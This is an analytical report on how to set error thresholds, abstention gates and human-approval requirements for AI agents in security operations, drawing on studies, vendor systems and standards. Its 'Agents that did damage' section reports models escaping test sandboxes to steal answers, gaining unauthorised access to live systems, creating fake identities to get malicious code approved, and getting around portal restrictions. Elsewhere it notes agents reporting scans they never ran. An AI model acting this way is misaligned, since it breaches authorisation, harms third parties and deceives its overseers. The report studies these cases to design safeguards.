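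Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Most valued language models for reports and summaries, but a majority rejected them for core decisions such as detecting and analysing incidents. Their main worry was missed attacks, because colleagues might stop checking what the model had dismissed, whereas the usual complaint in security operations has long been false positives. The phishing trial supports that fear, since its clearest effect was on malicious emails that the agent had labelled harmless. The interviews record opinions, though, and Thurner and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have overstated how carefully they check a model's output.

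Comparisons with human judgment also need a realistic baseline. In *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), three analysts from one organisation reviewed the same queue of 2,000 unranked alerts. One escalated 62% of them, another 24% and the third 17%, and their agreement was no better than chance. The paper concludes that unranked queues are hard to judge consistently, but speed could explain the disagreement equally well. Four analysts made 13,798 decisions in sessions of about 45 minutes, or less than two seconds per alert if they kept to that time. At that pace, requiring human approval provides very little checking.

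### What to show when the gate withholds an action

When a gate withholds an action and passes the case to a person, the operator has to decide what that person sees. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this choice in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti. A model classified whether an animal was present and deferred to a person when its score fell in a range where it tended to be less reliable than people.

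In the study, 198 online participants each judged 80 deferred images. The researchers varied whether participants were told that the model had deferred and whether they were told what it would have predicted. They chose the images so that the model was right on exactly half. The table gives the share of images that participants judged correctly. The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

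| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Participants did best when they knew that the model had deferred but not what it would have predicted. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people who know about the deferral expect a difficult image and concentrate harder, although they did not test that explanation.

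The predictions did harm because wrong ones affected accuracy more than correct ones did. When deferral was not mentioned, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Participants and the model tended to find the same images difficult, so wrong predictions usually reached people who were already unsure. Seeing the prediction increased agreement with the model by 11.6 points when participants had little confidence in their own answer, but by only 4.5 points when they had a lot.

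Showing the withheld action may sometimes be better than hiding it. With effects of 5.1 and 8.7 points, showing the prediction improves average accuracy if the model is right on more than about 63% of the withheld cases. This wildlife model was right on 58% of all the images on which it deferred. In the running example, the middle threshold withholds 455 actions, of which 360 (79%) are sound. If analysts reacted as these participants did, showing them the withheld actions would lead to about 18 more sound isolations and 8 more needless ones. That is a good trade only if failing to make a justified isolation does nearly half as much harm as making a needless one, as it might during a fast-moving attack.

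A third option, which the experiment did not include, is to show the evidence and the reason for stopping without recommending an action. The handoff that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian ask for can take this form, which limits the agent to analysis. No experiment on security analysts seems to have compared this option with the alternatives. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies of any kind measure how such signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate.

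The wildlife experiment also shows why an analyst's average accuracy overstates the value of a handover. Individual volunteers matched the consensus on about 96% of ordinary images from the same cameras, but participants who knew nothing about the model got only 58% of the deferred images right. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because these were different people and the selection of images made the task harder. Still, a gate that works well will send people the hardest cases, so an operator who assumes that they will solve nearly all of them is underestimating how many errors will remain after the model abstains.

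### When human approval is a real check

The best argument for advisory use is that people have information the agent lacks. One security manager told Thurner and colleagues that a model kept flagging the organisation's nightly backups as suspicious, because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. Anyone on the team would have recognised the backups. In the migration scenario, an analyst who has heard about the migration can reject the isolation in seconds, however high the agent's confidence. The catch rate for such errors could be far higher than the phishing analysts' 46%, since those analysts had little information that the agent lacked.

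The argument against relying on analyst approval is that it becomes routine. An analyst who has approved 97 sound suggestions in a row and faces a growing queue has good reason to approve the next one. If the analyst sees only the agent's summary, approval adds a delay and a signature but no new information. A looser threshold gives the analyst more suggestions to read, but it also makes bad ones common enough to keep the analyst alert.

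Which argument applies depends on the decision. Review is most likely to work when the analyst has a separate source of information, such as the calendar of approved changes, and enough time to consult it. It is least likely to work when the analyst is unsure, rushed or dependent on the agent's own account of the evidence. An analyst facing an unfamiliar intrusion at three in the morning is in that position, at a time when wrongly isolating a system or missing an attack can do the most damage.

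Practitioners disagree about whether automated actions should wait for approval. One analyst whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed considered automated actions too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, at least for locking an account, which an administrator can unlock the next day. Both could be right, because the second was talking about an action that is easy to reverse.

Evidence from cockpits, wildlife photographs and phishing emails supports the direction of these effects better than their size. Wrong advice lowered accuracy among students, online volunteers and professional analysts, so it would probably affect incident responders too. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their specific results to hold across other datasets, uses or levels of expertise. When they gave the same survey to two experts who worked with the images, mentioning the deferral helped both, but the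 other results differed. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), who studied 892 Reddit posts by security practitioners, also point out that little is known about how such tools are used in practice.

None of these studies measured how often analysts catch a needless isolation proposed by a language-model agent during a live incident. An operator could measure this with Bono's method, by occasionally planting a wrong suggestion in the approval queue and blocking it from running. Analysts caught only about half of the planted errors in the phishing trial, so assuming a 90% catch rate before such a test would be unwise.

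## Records of deployed systems and of incidents

Microsoft has published two precision thresholds for isolating a machine. One product recommends isolation to an analyst at 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten recommendations should be right, and another isolates machines automatically at 99%. Microsoft therefore tolerates ten times as much error in recommendations as in automatic isolation. Under the server costs used earlier, that ratio would suit analysts who catch 90% of bad suggestions, but analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial caught only 46% of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two precision figures do not measure the same thing.

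### Guided response: advice at 90%

Microsoft launched guided response, part of its Copilot for Security, in April 2024. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes two models behind it. One classifies each incident as a real attack, a false alarm or harmless activity worth knowing about. The other recommends containing an account, isolating a machine or stopping a virtual machine. Both are random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the paper documents a threshold in use, but not one applied to a language model.

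At the 90% threshold, the first model graded 41% of incidents and abstained on the other 59%. The second had an average coverage of 62%. Freitas and Gharib thought full automation was often impractical because it would need around 99% confidence to avoid disabling critical systems by mistake.

In a test on one region, the model graded 220 of 1,149 real attacks (19%) as something else. They call such errors rare and give a rate of 2.4%, but that is a share of all 9,160 incidents in the test, most of which were not attacks. The model graded every incident in that test. The threshold would probably have withheld some of the errors, but there is no similar breakdown with the threshold in place.

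The action model's 99% precision is weak evidence of how rarely it recommends needless isolations. Freitas and Gharib measured precision only on alerts where an analyst had taken one of the three actions, so the test measures whether the model would have chosen the same one. A model could score perfectly and still recommend isolating a healthy machine after an alert on which no analyst would have acted. Customers confirmed 89% of the recommendations they responded to and dismissed the rest, but the phishing trial showed that analysts also confirm wrong advice.

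### Attack disruption: action at 99%

An automated system in Microsoft Defender links alerts from devices, email and accounts into a single incident, then contains or isolates a device, or suspends an account, during the attack. Microsoft's documentation defines confidence as the precision of each detector, which the company keeps at 99% or higher on production data. This corresponds to a selective risk of at most 1%. New detectors first run in audit mode, where Microsoft can check their verdicts before they trigger anything, and a customer's security team can undo any action.

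A 1% risk of wrongly isolating a machine is worth taking if the mistake would do no more than 100 times as much harm as holding back. In the earlier example, wrongly isolating the production server did 500 times as much harm as a handover, so the risk was too high. If quick rollback cut the harm to a tenth, the ratio would fall to 50 and the risk would be acceptable. Microsoft's design also limits the harm, because automatic isolation ends after a set time and, when Microsoft announced it, applied only to workstations.

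Microsoft's announcement describes an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company, in which a user opened a malicious file. Two detectors raised alerts at 09:23:20. The software decided to isolate the machine at 09:25:02 and finished at 09:25:28. Connecting the alerts and judging the threat took 102 of the 128 seconds. Microsoft observed no further malicious activity and argues that waiting for a person could have let the attacker steal credentials. That is plausible, but the incident is a single success that the vendor chose to publicise.

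A precision figure also leaves out the attacks the system missed and the number of times it acted. If one action in 100 is wrong, Defender causes 10 mistaken interruptions in 1,000 actions and 1,000 in 100,000. Past precision also doesn't protect against someone who deliberately triggers the response. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reports a warning from the SANS Institute, a security training and research body, that under certain conditions an attacker could use the automation to disable every user account.

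### Escalation by rule instead of by score

*Agent-First Tool APIs* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business system whose agents create maintenance tickets, update store records and manage staff training. Each tool has a preset risk level, which software raises if, for example, a call would affect more than ten records, cross from one brand to another or be impossible to undo. Calls that reach the "high" level wait for a person's approval, however confident the agent is.

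Over four weeks the agents made 1,247 calls that would change something. Pan and Hou report an average escalation rate of 18.3% and count 23 needless escalations, or 1.84% of the calls. If 18.3% is the share of calls escalated, people received about 228 requests, and roughly one in ten was needless. Pan and Hou counted an escalation as needless only if the rules had misjudged the risk, as when a newly created role lacked a permission flag. People may have approved most of the other requests unchanged, so this share is not directly comparable with the middle threshold in the running example, where four in five of the withheld actions were sound. Pan and Hou give no figure for wrong actions that ran.

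The system also has a confidence score. When it falls below 0.7, the agent has to clarify what is meant, for instance when "downtown branch" matches two stores. The calibrated version of the score gives 30% weight to an estimate by the tool's author and 70% to the tool's success rate over its last 100 calls. It therefore measures how reliable a tool has been lately, so a sound call and a disastrous call to the same tool could get the same score. In a test of 20 tasks, tools scoring above 0.8 succeeded 91% of the time and those below 0.6 succeeded 48% of the time. This is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

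The table collects the published figures. In every row, the people who built the system also measured it.

| System | What it does without approval | Requirement | Withheld or escalated | Published errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided response, grading incidents | Nothing | 90% precision | 59% of incidents | 19% of real attacks misgraded in one region, with no threshold applied |
| Guided response, recommending actions | Nothing | 90% precision | 38% | About 1%, on alerts where analysts had acted |
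| Defender attack disruption | Contains or isolates devices, contains or disables accounts | 99% precision | No figure | At most 1% of detector hits |
| System of Pan and Hou | Low-risk and medium-risk changes | Risk rules | 18.3% of changes | 1.84% of changes escalated needlessly, no figure for wrong changes |

### Rare attacks in a long queue

Attacks make up a far smaller share of real alert queues than of most test sets. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from a working security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were true attacks. Another 27% were attempts that compromised nothing, and 49% correctly matched activity that had a legitimate business explanation, much as in the migration scenario.

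At that rate, a system needs evidence that multiplies the odds by about a million to be 99% sure of a true attack. The middle threshold in the running example multiplied them by 12. In a queue of 100,000 alerts with ten attacks, an agent with the error rates from *SIR-Bench* would pass on nearly all ten attacks and about 26,600 false alarms. This helps explain why Defender waits for several signals to agree. One alert is almost never enough, but three independent signals that each multiply the odds by 100 would be. The requirement is looser if blocking a failed attempt also counts as a correct action, as many teams would say it does.

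Closing an alert is also an action, and a wrong closure can leave an attack uninvestigated. The low rate makes it tempting to accept this risk, because almost every closure will be right. Canale simulated this with a language model, which closed about 90% of the false alarms. An operations centre that measured only its workload would have seen a large improvement. But the model also closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts in which it was shown an attack, which left between 12 and 17 of the 39 detected attacks with no alert in the queue.

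*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares agents on both the share of alerts they send to analysts and the share of attacks they miss. In its test of 1,247 alerts, agents that had retrieved no records were especially likely to dismiss attacks, apparently because they took an empty search as evidence that the alert was harmless. The paper's own system never reached a verdict on an attack without retrieving records, and it missed seven attacks in total. A gate can require retrieved records by checking the tool log before it lets an agent close an alert. The agent's own report is not enough, because Elastic found in its tests that models sometimes report a verdict from a malware-scanning service they never called.

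Field results on closures are harder to interpret. *CORTEX* (2025) cites AACT, a system that learns from analysts' past decisions and automatically closes alerts it considers harmless, as one of several with low rates of missed attacks. Such a system will tend to repeat analysts' consistent mistakes, and comparing its decisions with theirs cannot reveal those mistakes. In cloud security, Markovic (2026), in *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded*, reports that an AI agent changed the grade of 75% of 9,967 findings rated "high". About half of its verdicts relied on evidence beyond the flagged resource, context that an alert lacks. The count of downgrades doesn't show whether the weaknesses were in fact less dangerous.

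### Agents that did damage

In the summer of 2026, several AI developers disclosed serious agent incidents, all of which happened during model tests. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to the test.

A threshold against hallucinated actions would probably not have stopped the models from breaking in to steal the answers. Stealing them shortens the task, so it is not a hallucinated action under the definition by effect, and the break-in would have received a high score even from a perfect confidence measure based on that definition. The missing safeguard was a check on whether anyone had authorised the models to access that system.

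On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One of these intrusions went unnoticed for months. TechTarget attributes several of the summer's incidents to an unintended opening, such as internet access or a configuration error, rather than to a malicious aim. If a model mistakes a live environment for a closed test, a score based on its own certainty will reflect the same error, but a firewall that allows connections only to the test machines will still block the attack.

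On 5 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created fake online identities during a test to persuade a developer to approve malicious code. The fake identities may have served the model's task, in which case a threshold against hallucinated actions would have let them through. A separate model that checks whether each proposed action is authorised, as in the gate that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested, would have been more likely to stop them.

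These agents were taking security tests, not defending a network, so the incidents don't show how often a response agent would isolate a healthy server. A concern closer to operations is that an agent can make one wrong decision and then worsen the situation by acting on it, as Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has studied incident-response agents, told TechTarget. A threshold applied to each step may miss this, because if a needless restart leaves a service unstable, the evidence for a second restart is stronger than it was for the first.

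### Damage from acting too late

Microsoft has also described an intrusion in which automatic disruption came after most of the harm. The attacker took over an account and used it to copy the database of Active Directory, the system that controls accounts and passwords across a Windows network. This exposed the whole organisation's credentials, and Microsoft concluded that preventing a complete takeover was "no longer feasible". The attacker then planted a hidden access point on the mail server and gained access to the contents of every mailbox. The software ended an administrator account's sessions only later, when the attacker used a known hacking tool.

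Faster action after the credentials were copied might have protected only the mailboxes. To protect the credentials, Defender would have had to suspend the account on earlier and weaker signs, if there were any, and a 99% precision requirement makes that difficult. A lower threshold could be worth many false alarms here, because an hour's suspension is easy to reverse and far less disruptive than replacing every password in an organisation.

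False alerts can cause inaction, as a strict threshold can. In the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, which *CORTEX* cites as a warning, a security product raised alerts, but they got lost among the false ones. Sending more withheld actions to people adds to the alerts they already have to review.

### Whether waiting has become more expensive

Attackers' use of AI could make every abstention more harmful. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency found AI was making attackers faster, more persistent and able to work at a larger scale for less money. The attackers run software written for authorised security testing on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC blog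 post behind that report, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, also noted that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness.

The evidence is very recent. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities. The two statements could both be true, since attackers can use AI against old weaknesses. But neither account gives the time between a break-in and serious damage, so an operator can't use them to calculate the harm from a ten-minute delay.

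The direction of the effect is clearer. Chow's rule implies that if an attack does twice as much damage while the agent waits, the acceptable chance of a wrong action roughly doubles. More attacks also make a larger share of alerts real, which lowers the selective risk at any threshold. Persistent attackers could have the opposite effect by generating enough activity to provoke needless isolations. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026) argues that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is probably that an attacker whose agent crashes a server can move on to another victim, while the defender has to repair the server.

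A few weeks before the NCSC's post, *Report claims AI is recommending risky security moves* (Cawley, 2026) warned about acting on AI advice. The warning is probably based on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers by Illumio, which sells tools for limiting what software can reach on a network. According to *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls* (Lagonsin, 2026), 35% of respondents said that AI had made a recommendation that would have created a security risk if followed, and 24% said that it had produced or triggered an unauthorised action.

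These are shares of respondents, so a company that received one risky suggestion among 100,000 counts the same as one that received a thousand. The 35% also includes only recommendations that somebody recognised as risky, so it doesn't measure how many got past reviewers. It does confirm that many companies have encountered bad advice. Illumio concludes that companies should restrict what AI can reach instead of trying to predict its every action. This is a reasonable position, but Illumio sells products that impose such restrictions.

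Companies seem to be granting AI more authority than they are comfortable with. In the Illumio survey, 70% had let AI make decisions that required human approval a year earlier, and only 49% could fully see and audit what their agents did. Pogorelec (2026), in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone*, reports that 77% hesitate to let AI act without approval. The NCSC's account strengthens the case for fast, reversible containment, and the Illumio survey is a reason to require human approval for other changes. These recommendations concern different actions, so an operator can accept both.

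### Outcomes that nobody observes

When a gate withholds an isolation, nobody learns what the isolation would have done. Suppose the operator in the running example checks every action that passed the middle threshold and finds that 5 of the 545 were hallucinated. The selective risk is then 0.9%. But if nobody follows up on the 455 withheld actions, the operator can't tell whether the gate stopped nearly all the hallucinations or only good actions. The miss rate could be anything from about 1%, if all 455 were hallucinated, to 100%, if none were.

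Investigating a random sample of the withheld actions narrows this range quickly. If 21 out of 100 sampled actions turned out to be hallucinated, the true number among all 455 would probably be between 65 and 135, and the miss rate between about 4% and 7%. The sample has to be random because analysts who choose the cases themselves tend to pick suspicious ones. Audit mode serves a similar purpose before deployment by letting the operator compare what the software would have done with what happened without it. Neither method works fully when an analyst takes the withheld action anyway. If an analyst disconnects a machine and nothing further happens, the isolation may have stopped an attack, or there may have been no attack.

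Closed alerts have the same problem, which can grow over time. *The Exclusion Ratchet* distinguishes closing an alert from narrowing the rule that produced it. An analyst can reopen a closed alert, but a narrowed rule produces no alert for the excluded activity, so a later attack of that kind leaves nothing in the queue to sample. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) finds that operations centres still lack a standard, auditable way to feed later outcomes back into their filters. Without one, a filter may learn to suppress more and more alerts, or an attacker may train it to ignore certain activity.

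Published records are also selective. Journalists report break-ins at well-known companies, but few people would write about an agent that mistakenly disconnected a laptop for ten minutes, although such errors may be far more common. Vendors choose which figures to release and which customers to feature. Microsoft published a timeline of the isolation at QNET, timed to the second, but vendors have little reason to publish one for an office worker cut off from the network by a false alarm.

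## Reliability requirements for automated response and for advisory use

Published records do not show how often deployed agents make mistakes, so an operator might look to standards and official guidance for an acceptable rate. Among the main documents, only IEC 61508, an engineering standard that predates today's language models, gives failure probabilities. AI guidance and law set out principles and leave operators to derive their own numbers.

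### Failure probabilities in safety engineering

IEC 61508 is an international standard for safety functions, which are automatic protections such as cutting off fuel when a boiler overheats. It defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. For a function that has to act more often, the level limits the hourly rate of dangerous failures.

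| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10<sup>−6</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−6</sup> |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 10<sup>−8</sup> to 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10<sup>−9</sup> to 10<sup>−8</sup> |

A gate resembles a safety function because it has to act whenever the agent proposes a hallucinated action. Its miss rate is then its probability of failing when needed, and the 5% limit that Hammar and colleagues chose falls within level 1.

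But an agent uses its gate far more than once a year, so a miss rate that looks acceptable for a rarely used protection can be far too high. If the agent makes 2,000 proposals a day and 10% are hallucinated, a gate with a 5% miss rate lets through 10 hallucinated actions a day, or about 0.4 an hour. Even if only one in 1,000 of those were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be about 40 times the upper limit for level 1.

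The comparison is only approximate. Engineers calculate the standard's probabilities from random hardware faults, but for software mistakes they follow prescribed development and testing methods. A hallucination is more like a software mistake, since the same situation can produce it every time. Safety engineers can also usually identify a safe state, such as a boiler with no fuel, while a security team facing possible ransomware may not have one.

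### Principles in official guidance

In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine agencies from seven countries advise operators of power plants, waterworks and similar facilities on using AI with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop, and to set performance thresholds below which a plant returns to conventional automation. They also warn that staff who depend on AI may lose the skills to run equipment manually, which would weaken any manual fallback.

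The guidance is voluntary and sets no error rate. In its example of an AI system that predicts generator failures, the agencies give numerical targets for downtime, maintenance costs and network use, but ask only that false alarms be "rare". They do tell operators to compare false positives with the number of real events.

The guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies is stricter in that it recommends agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this rules out automated isolation of a production server at any error rate. Yet the agencies also advise operators on how to handle riskier actions, which they should classify by impact, likelihood and reversibility. High-impact actions, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records, should require human approval, and designers or operators, never the agent, should decide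 which actions need it. For moderate stakes, the agencies suggest having several agents agree, although the experiments on agreement between models give reason to doubt that safeguard.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also sets no numerical reliability requirement. Its AI Risk Management Framework defines risk by an event's probability and the size of its consequences, but lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile of December 2025 covers the use of AI in cyber defence and ranks security outcomes by priority, but does not specify error rates.

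### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will be binding on high-risk systems, but it does not set an error rate either. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and their instructions for use to declare that level and the metrics behind it. A vendor could perhaps comply by declaring whichever of the three error rates looks best, so a buyer should ask which denominator the declared rate uses. Figures may come later, since *Article 15* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks.

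The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it safely. They must also remain aware of automation bias, particularly with systems that supply information or recommendations. The drafters evidently did not assume that human oversight makes advice safe.

Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

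Many security agents will probably fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a list of examples based on draft guidelines, excludes an AI system that monitors a power grid's networks for intruders and alerts security staff. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's analysis of the same draft, notes that a system counts as high-risk if it controls or supervises another system with a safety function. An agent that could disconnect a plant's safety controller might therefore be harder to classify than one that isolates office laptops.

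The Commission's examples are also relevant to whether advisory systems can be allowed more risk. They exclude a system that warns grid operators of a coming outage, on the grounds that a false warning does not itself cause an outage, but include an anomaly detector that supports decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures. Since both systems only advise, the classification seems to depend largely on how closely the advice is tied to a critical decision.

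### Granting authority one kind of action at a time

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, August 2026), a practitioner's scheme, comes closer to a working procedure. It proposes a table with a row for each security workflow in which an agent's mistakes could be damaging or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who is accountable for it, and where a person can approve or reverse its actions. It also lists the harm that remains possible, the events that would reopen the decision, and an expiry date.

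Writing for SANS, Zeltser distinguishes five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. Each gets its own level of autonomy:

- **Manual:** a person does all the work.
- **Advisory:** the agent recommends, and a person carries out the action.
- **Supervised:** the agent acts once a person has approved the action.
- **Conditional:** the agent acts alone within set limits, and a person handles exceptions.
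- **Independent:** the agent acts alone, and a person audits its actions afterwards.

An agent that removes phishing emails might read mailboxes on its own but need approval for each deletion. If it moved messages into a recoverable quarantine instead of deleting them, it could handle routine removals without approval.

The matrix gives no error rates, and actions of the same kind can do different amounts of harm. Isolating a spare laptop and isolating a payment server would presumably both count as writing, because each changes a system's settings. Zeltser therefore also weighs how far the damage from a mistake could spread against how quickly someone could reverse it. An operator would probably need separate rows for isolating laptops and isolating servers.

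### From kinds of action to a tolerated rate

An operator can sort actions by those two properties and use Chow's rule to set a maximum error rate for each class. For isolating the production server, that rate was 0.2%, or 2% if staff can end a needless outage within an hour. Irreversible actions, such as wiping a disk without a backup, should not be automated at all.

The number of actions also limits the acceptable error rate. Suppose a business will accept one needless server isolation per quarter, and the agent proposes 20 isolations a day, or about 1,800 a quarter. The wrong-accept rate can be at most one in 1,800 proposals, or about 0.06%. If the gate lets half of the proposals through, the selective risk can be at most about 0.11%. This limit is stricter than the 0.2% from Chow's rule, so the operator should use the stricter one.

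The quarterly budget therefore limits the wrong-accept rate. The rate from Chow's rule applies to the actions that run or the suggestions an analyst reads, so the operator should check it against selective risk. A limit on the miss rate cannot replace either the budget or this check.

The operator then calibrates the threshold on past proposals of the same class. A limit of one in 1,800 requires at least 1,799 such proposals, about a quarter's worth.

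### Showing that the rate holds

The operator still has to test the chosen threshold on new cases. If a share p of the actions that pass the threshold is wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent actions is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 actions without an error. The table gives approximate numbers for other rates and for tests that do find errors.

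| Rate to demonstrate | Actions needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 150 | 240 | 310 |
| 0.2% | 1,500 | 2,400 | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

If 10 server isolations pass the gate each day, collecting 3,000 takes 300 days. The developer may well have replaced the model by then, and Zeltser treats a significant change of model as a reason to reopen the decision. Replaying recorded incidents is faster, but 3,000 isolations taken from 50 incidents are not 3,000 independent trials. A single organisation often can't gather this much evidence, though a vendor can by running new detectors in audit mode across many customers.

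Making an action easier to reverse also shortens the test, because the operator can tolerate a higher error rate. If the tolerated rate is 2% instead of 0.2%, the operator needs 150 error-free actions instead of 1,500. At 10 actions a day, that takes 15 days instead of five months.

If analysts approve an agent's actions before they are carried out, the analysts must also be tested, because the agent's tolerable error rate depends on how many of its errors they catch. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 90% of errors, they would have to catch all of 29 planted errors. The analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial caught 46% of the planted false alarms, so they would almost certainly have failed this test.

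Monitoring must continue after the test, and a fixed alarm level can mislead. Zeltser gives the removal of two legitimate emails in a quarter as an example of a reason to withdraw an agent's autonomy. If the agent removes 1,000 emails a quarter and 0.1% of its removals are wrong, chance alone would set off this alarm in about 26% of quarters. If it removes only 100 and 1% are wrong, the alarm would also go off in about 26% of quarters, so it would usually miss an error rate ten times as high. Operators should therefore adjust the alarm level to the number of actions and check a random sample of those actions, since users may not report every missing email.

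### Review load

A threshold also has to keep the number of abstentions within what analysts can review. Suppose an organisation's agents make 2,000 proposals a day and each review takes five minutes. If the gate abstains on 45% of proposals, about the same as the middle threshold in the running example, analysts must review 900 cases, which takes 75 hours a day. If it abstains on 10%, the 200 cases take about 17 hours. If each analyst can spend six hours a day on reviews, the stricter gate requires 13 analysts and the looser one requires three.

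A team of four has 24 hours of review time a day, enough for 288 cases, so it can handle an abstention rate of up to 14.4%. At 45%, it would fall behind by 612 cases a day and have a backlog of more than 3,000 after five days. The team could instead keep up by reviewing each case in 96 seconds, but approvals would become careless. The gate's own error rate would not reflect either problem, so it could stay low while attacks waited in the queue or analysts approved whatever the agent proposed.

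Abstaining also does more harm when there is a backlog, so a threshold chosen for an empty queue is too strict for a full one. Average staffing figures make this problem look smaller than it is, because an attack can produce many proposals in the same hour.

Requiring approval for every action takes even more time, because analysts must also read the proposals that pass the gate. If the withheld cases still need attention, 2,000 proposals take about 167 hours a day at any threshold. A stricter threshold reduces this work only if the team can safely ignore the withheld cases.

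No threshold in the running example would suit the team of four. At the looser threshold, the agent abstains on 20% of proposals, already more than the team can review. Of the actions that pass, 2.5% are hallucinated, which exceeds even the limit for quickly reversible isolations. The team would have to reduce the number of proposals, find a better confidence score, or stop using the agent for this class of action.

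### Whether approval can keep pace with many agents

TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) objects that companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands, and that human approval is not always the right safeguard. If 1,000 agents each made 2,000 proposals a day, reviewing 10% of them would take nearly 17,000 hours a day. The Australian Signals Directorate also acknowledges that agents can work faster than people can monitor them.

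This is a good argument against requiring people to approve every action, but they can approve classes of action in advance and review individual actions only when nobody could reverse a mistake in time. If one in 10,000 of those two million daily proposals were irreversible, people would have 200 to review, which would again take about 17 hours.

The other actions would run without review. If they all ran and 0.1% were wrong, there would be about 2,000 wrong actions a day. An organisation that adds agents therefore needs a lower error rate for each action, or easier and faster reversal. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) notes that several permitted steps can combine into an outcome nobody intended. Approving actions by class would not catch this, so operators also need to limit what each agent can reach.

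### Who answers, and what each mode requires

Official guidance and practitioners agree that a person should answer for what an agent does. CISA and its partners hold people responsible for functional safety, and Zeltser names an accountable person in each row of the matrix. That person needs records to find out what happened. Goli recommends that software outside the model make each authorisation decision and record the policy version, the inputs and any human approval. Goli describes a case in which an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got around access restrictions on an Australian government portal on 18 June 2026 and reached non-public files. Nobody notified the agency responsible until 10 September, 84 days later.

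A far higher error rate is acceptable for advice that leads to no direct action than for automatically isolating a system. If a lead in a threat hunt costs 50 to check and a true one prevents 1,000 in damage, checking is worthwhile even when nearly 95% of leads are false. In practice, the acceptable error rate is lower because of how people respond to frequent false alarms. It is much lower still when the advice is to close an alert.

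The table applies these steps to isolating a production server, and its third column also covers optional leads. The rates come from the invented costs used throughout and leave out the time analysts spend reviewing sound suggestions. No standard prescribes these rates, and a quarterly budget could make them stricter.

| | Automated response | Approval before action | Advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
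| Tolerated error | 0.2% of actions that run, or 2% if staff can reverse them within an hour | 0.4% of suggestions if analysts catch half the errors, 2% if they catch 90% | Up to 95% of optional leads, but the approval limits for advice to isolate a server |
| Evidence required | 1,500 error-free actions for 0.2%, or 150 for 2%, then random checks | 750 error-free suggestions for 0.4%, or 150 for 2%, plus a catch rate measured with planted errors | Records of how many leads proved useful, plus the approval tests for advice to isolate a server |
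| Fallback when the agent abstains | Handover with a deadline, then a milder reversible measure chosen in advance if nobody responds | An analyst investigates from the evidence, with the same deadline and backup measure | The analyst continues with the usual tools and procedures |
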